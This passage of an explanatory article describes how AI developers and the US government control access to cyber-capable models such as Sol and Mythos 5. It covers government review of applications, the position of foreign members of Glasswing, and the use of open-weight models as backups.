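OpenAI complied with the government's request but said such approval shouldn't become "the long-term default". It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing its models quickly, but its objection still has merit. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one without a law, a process or any oversight. A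 company refused this way would have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

The restrictions on both public models were temporary. Fable 5 later returned with stricter filters, and Sol was generally available by August. But the government has kept a role in deciding who gets the least restricted access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. Officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. But joint review makes the wait longer, and an applicant may not be able to tell whether the company or the government caused a refusal.

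### Defenders and governments outside the United States

By June, Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that they included Samsung and NATO. The June directive showed that foreign members could easily lose access to a model because of a US government decision, even if they had followed every rule. A foreign electricity company, for example, could have suddenly lost a model it relied on. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5, its notice mentioned only US organisations.

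Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intended to admit more organisations, both in the US and overseas. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that someone could divert the model to another use, and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A firm that protects an army's networks may therefore find it harder to get access than one that protects hospitals, even if both do purely defensive work.

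Anthropic is moving Glasswing partners to Specialized Access without a new review for current models, while newcomers need a review that involves the US government. Defense Access is probably easier to get from abroad. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity, which suggests it takes applicants from other countries.

Foreign governments can also work with developers as testers, as Britain's AISI does, or join programmes such as Google's Fairwind. These arrangements still depend on an American company and, in some cases, on the US government. A defender who can't risk losing access could keep an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 as a backup, because no developer or government can remotely withdraw a copy that runs on the defender's own machines.
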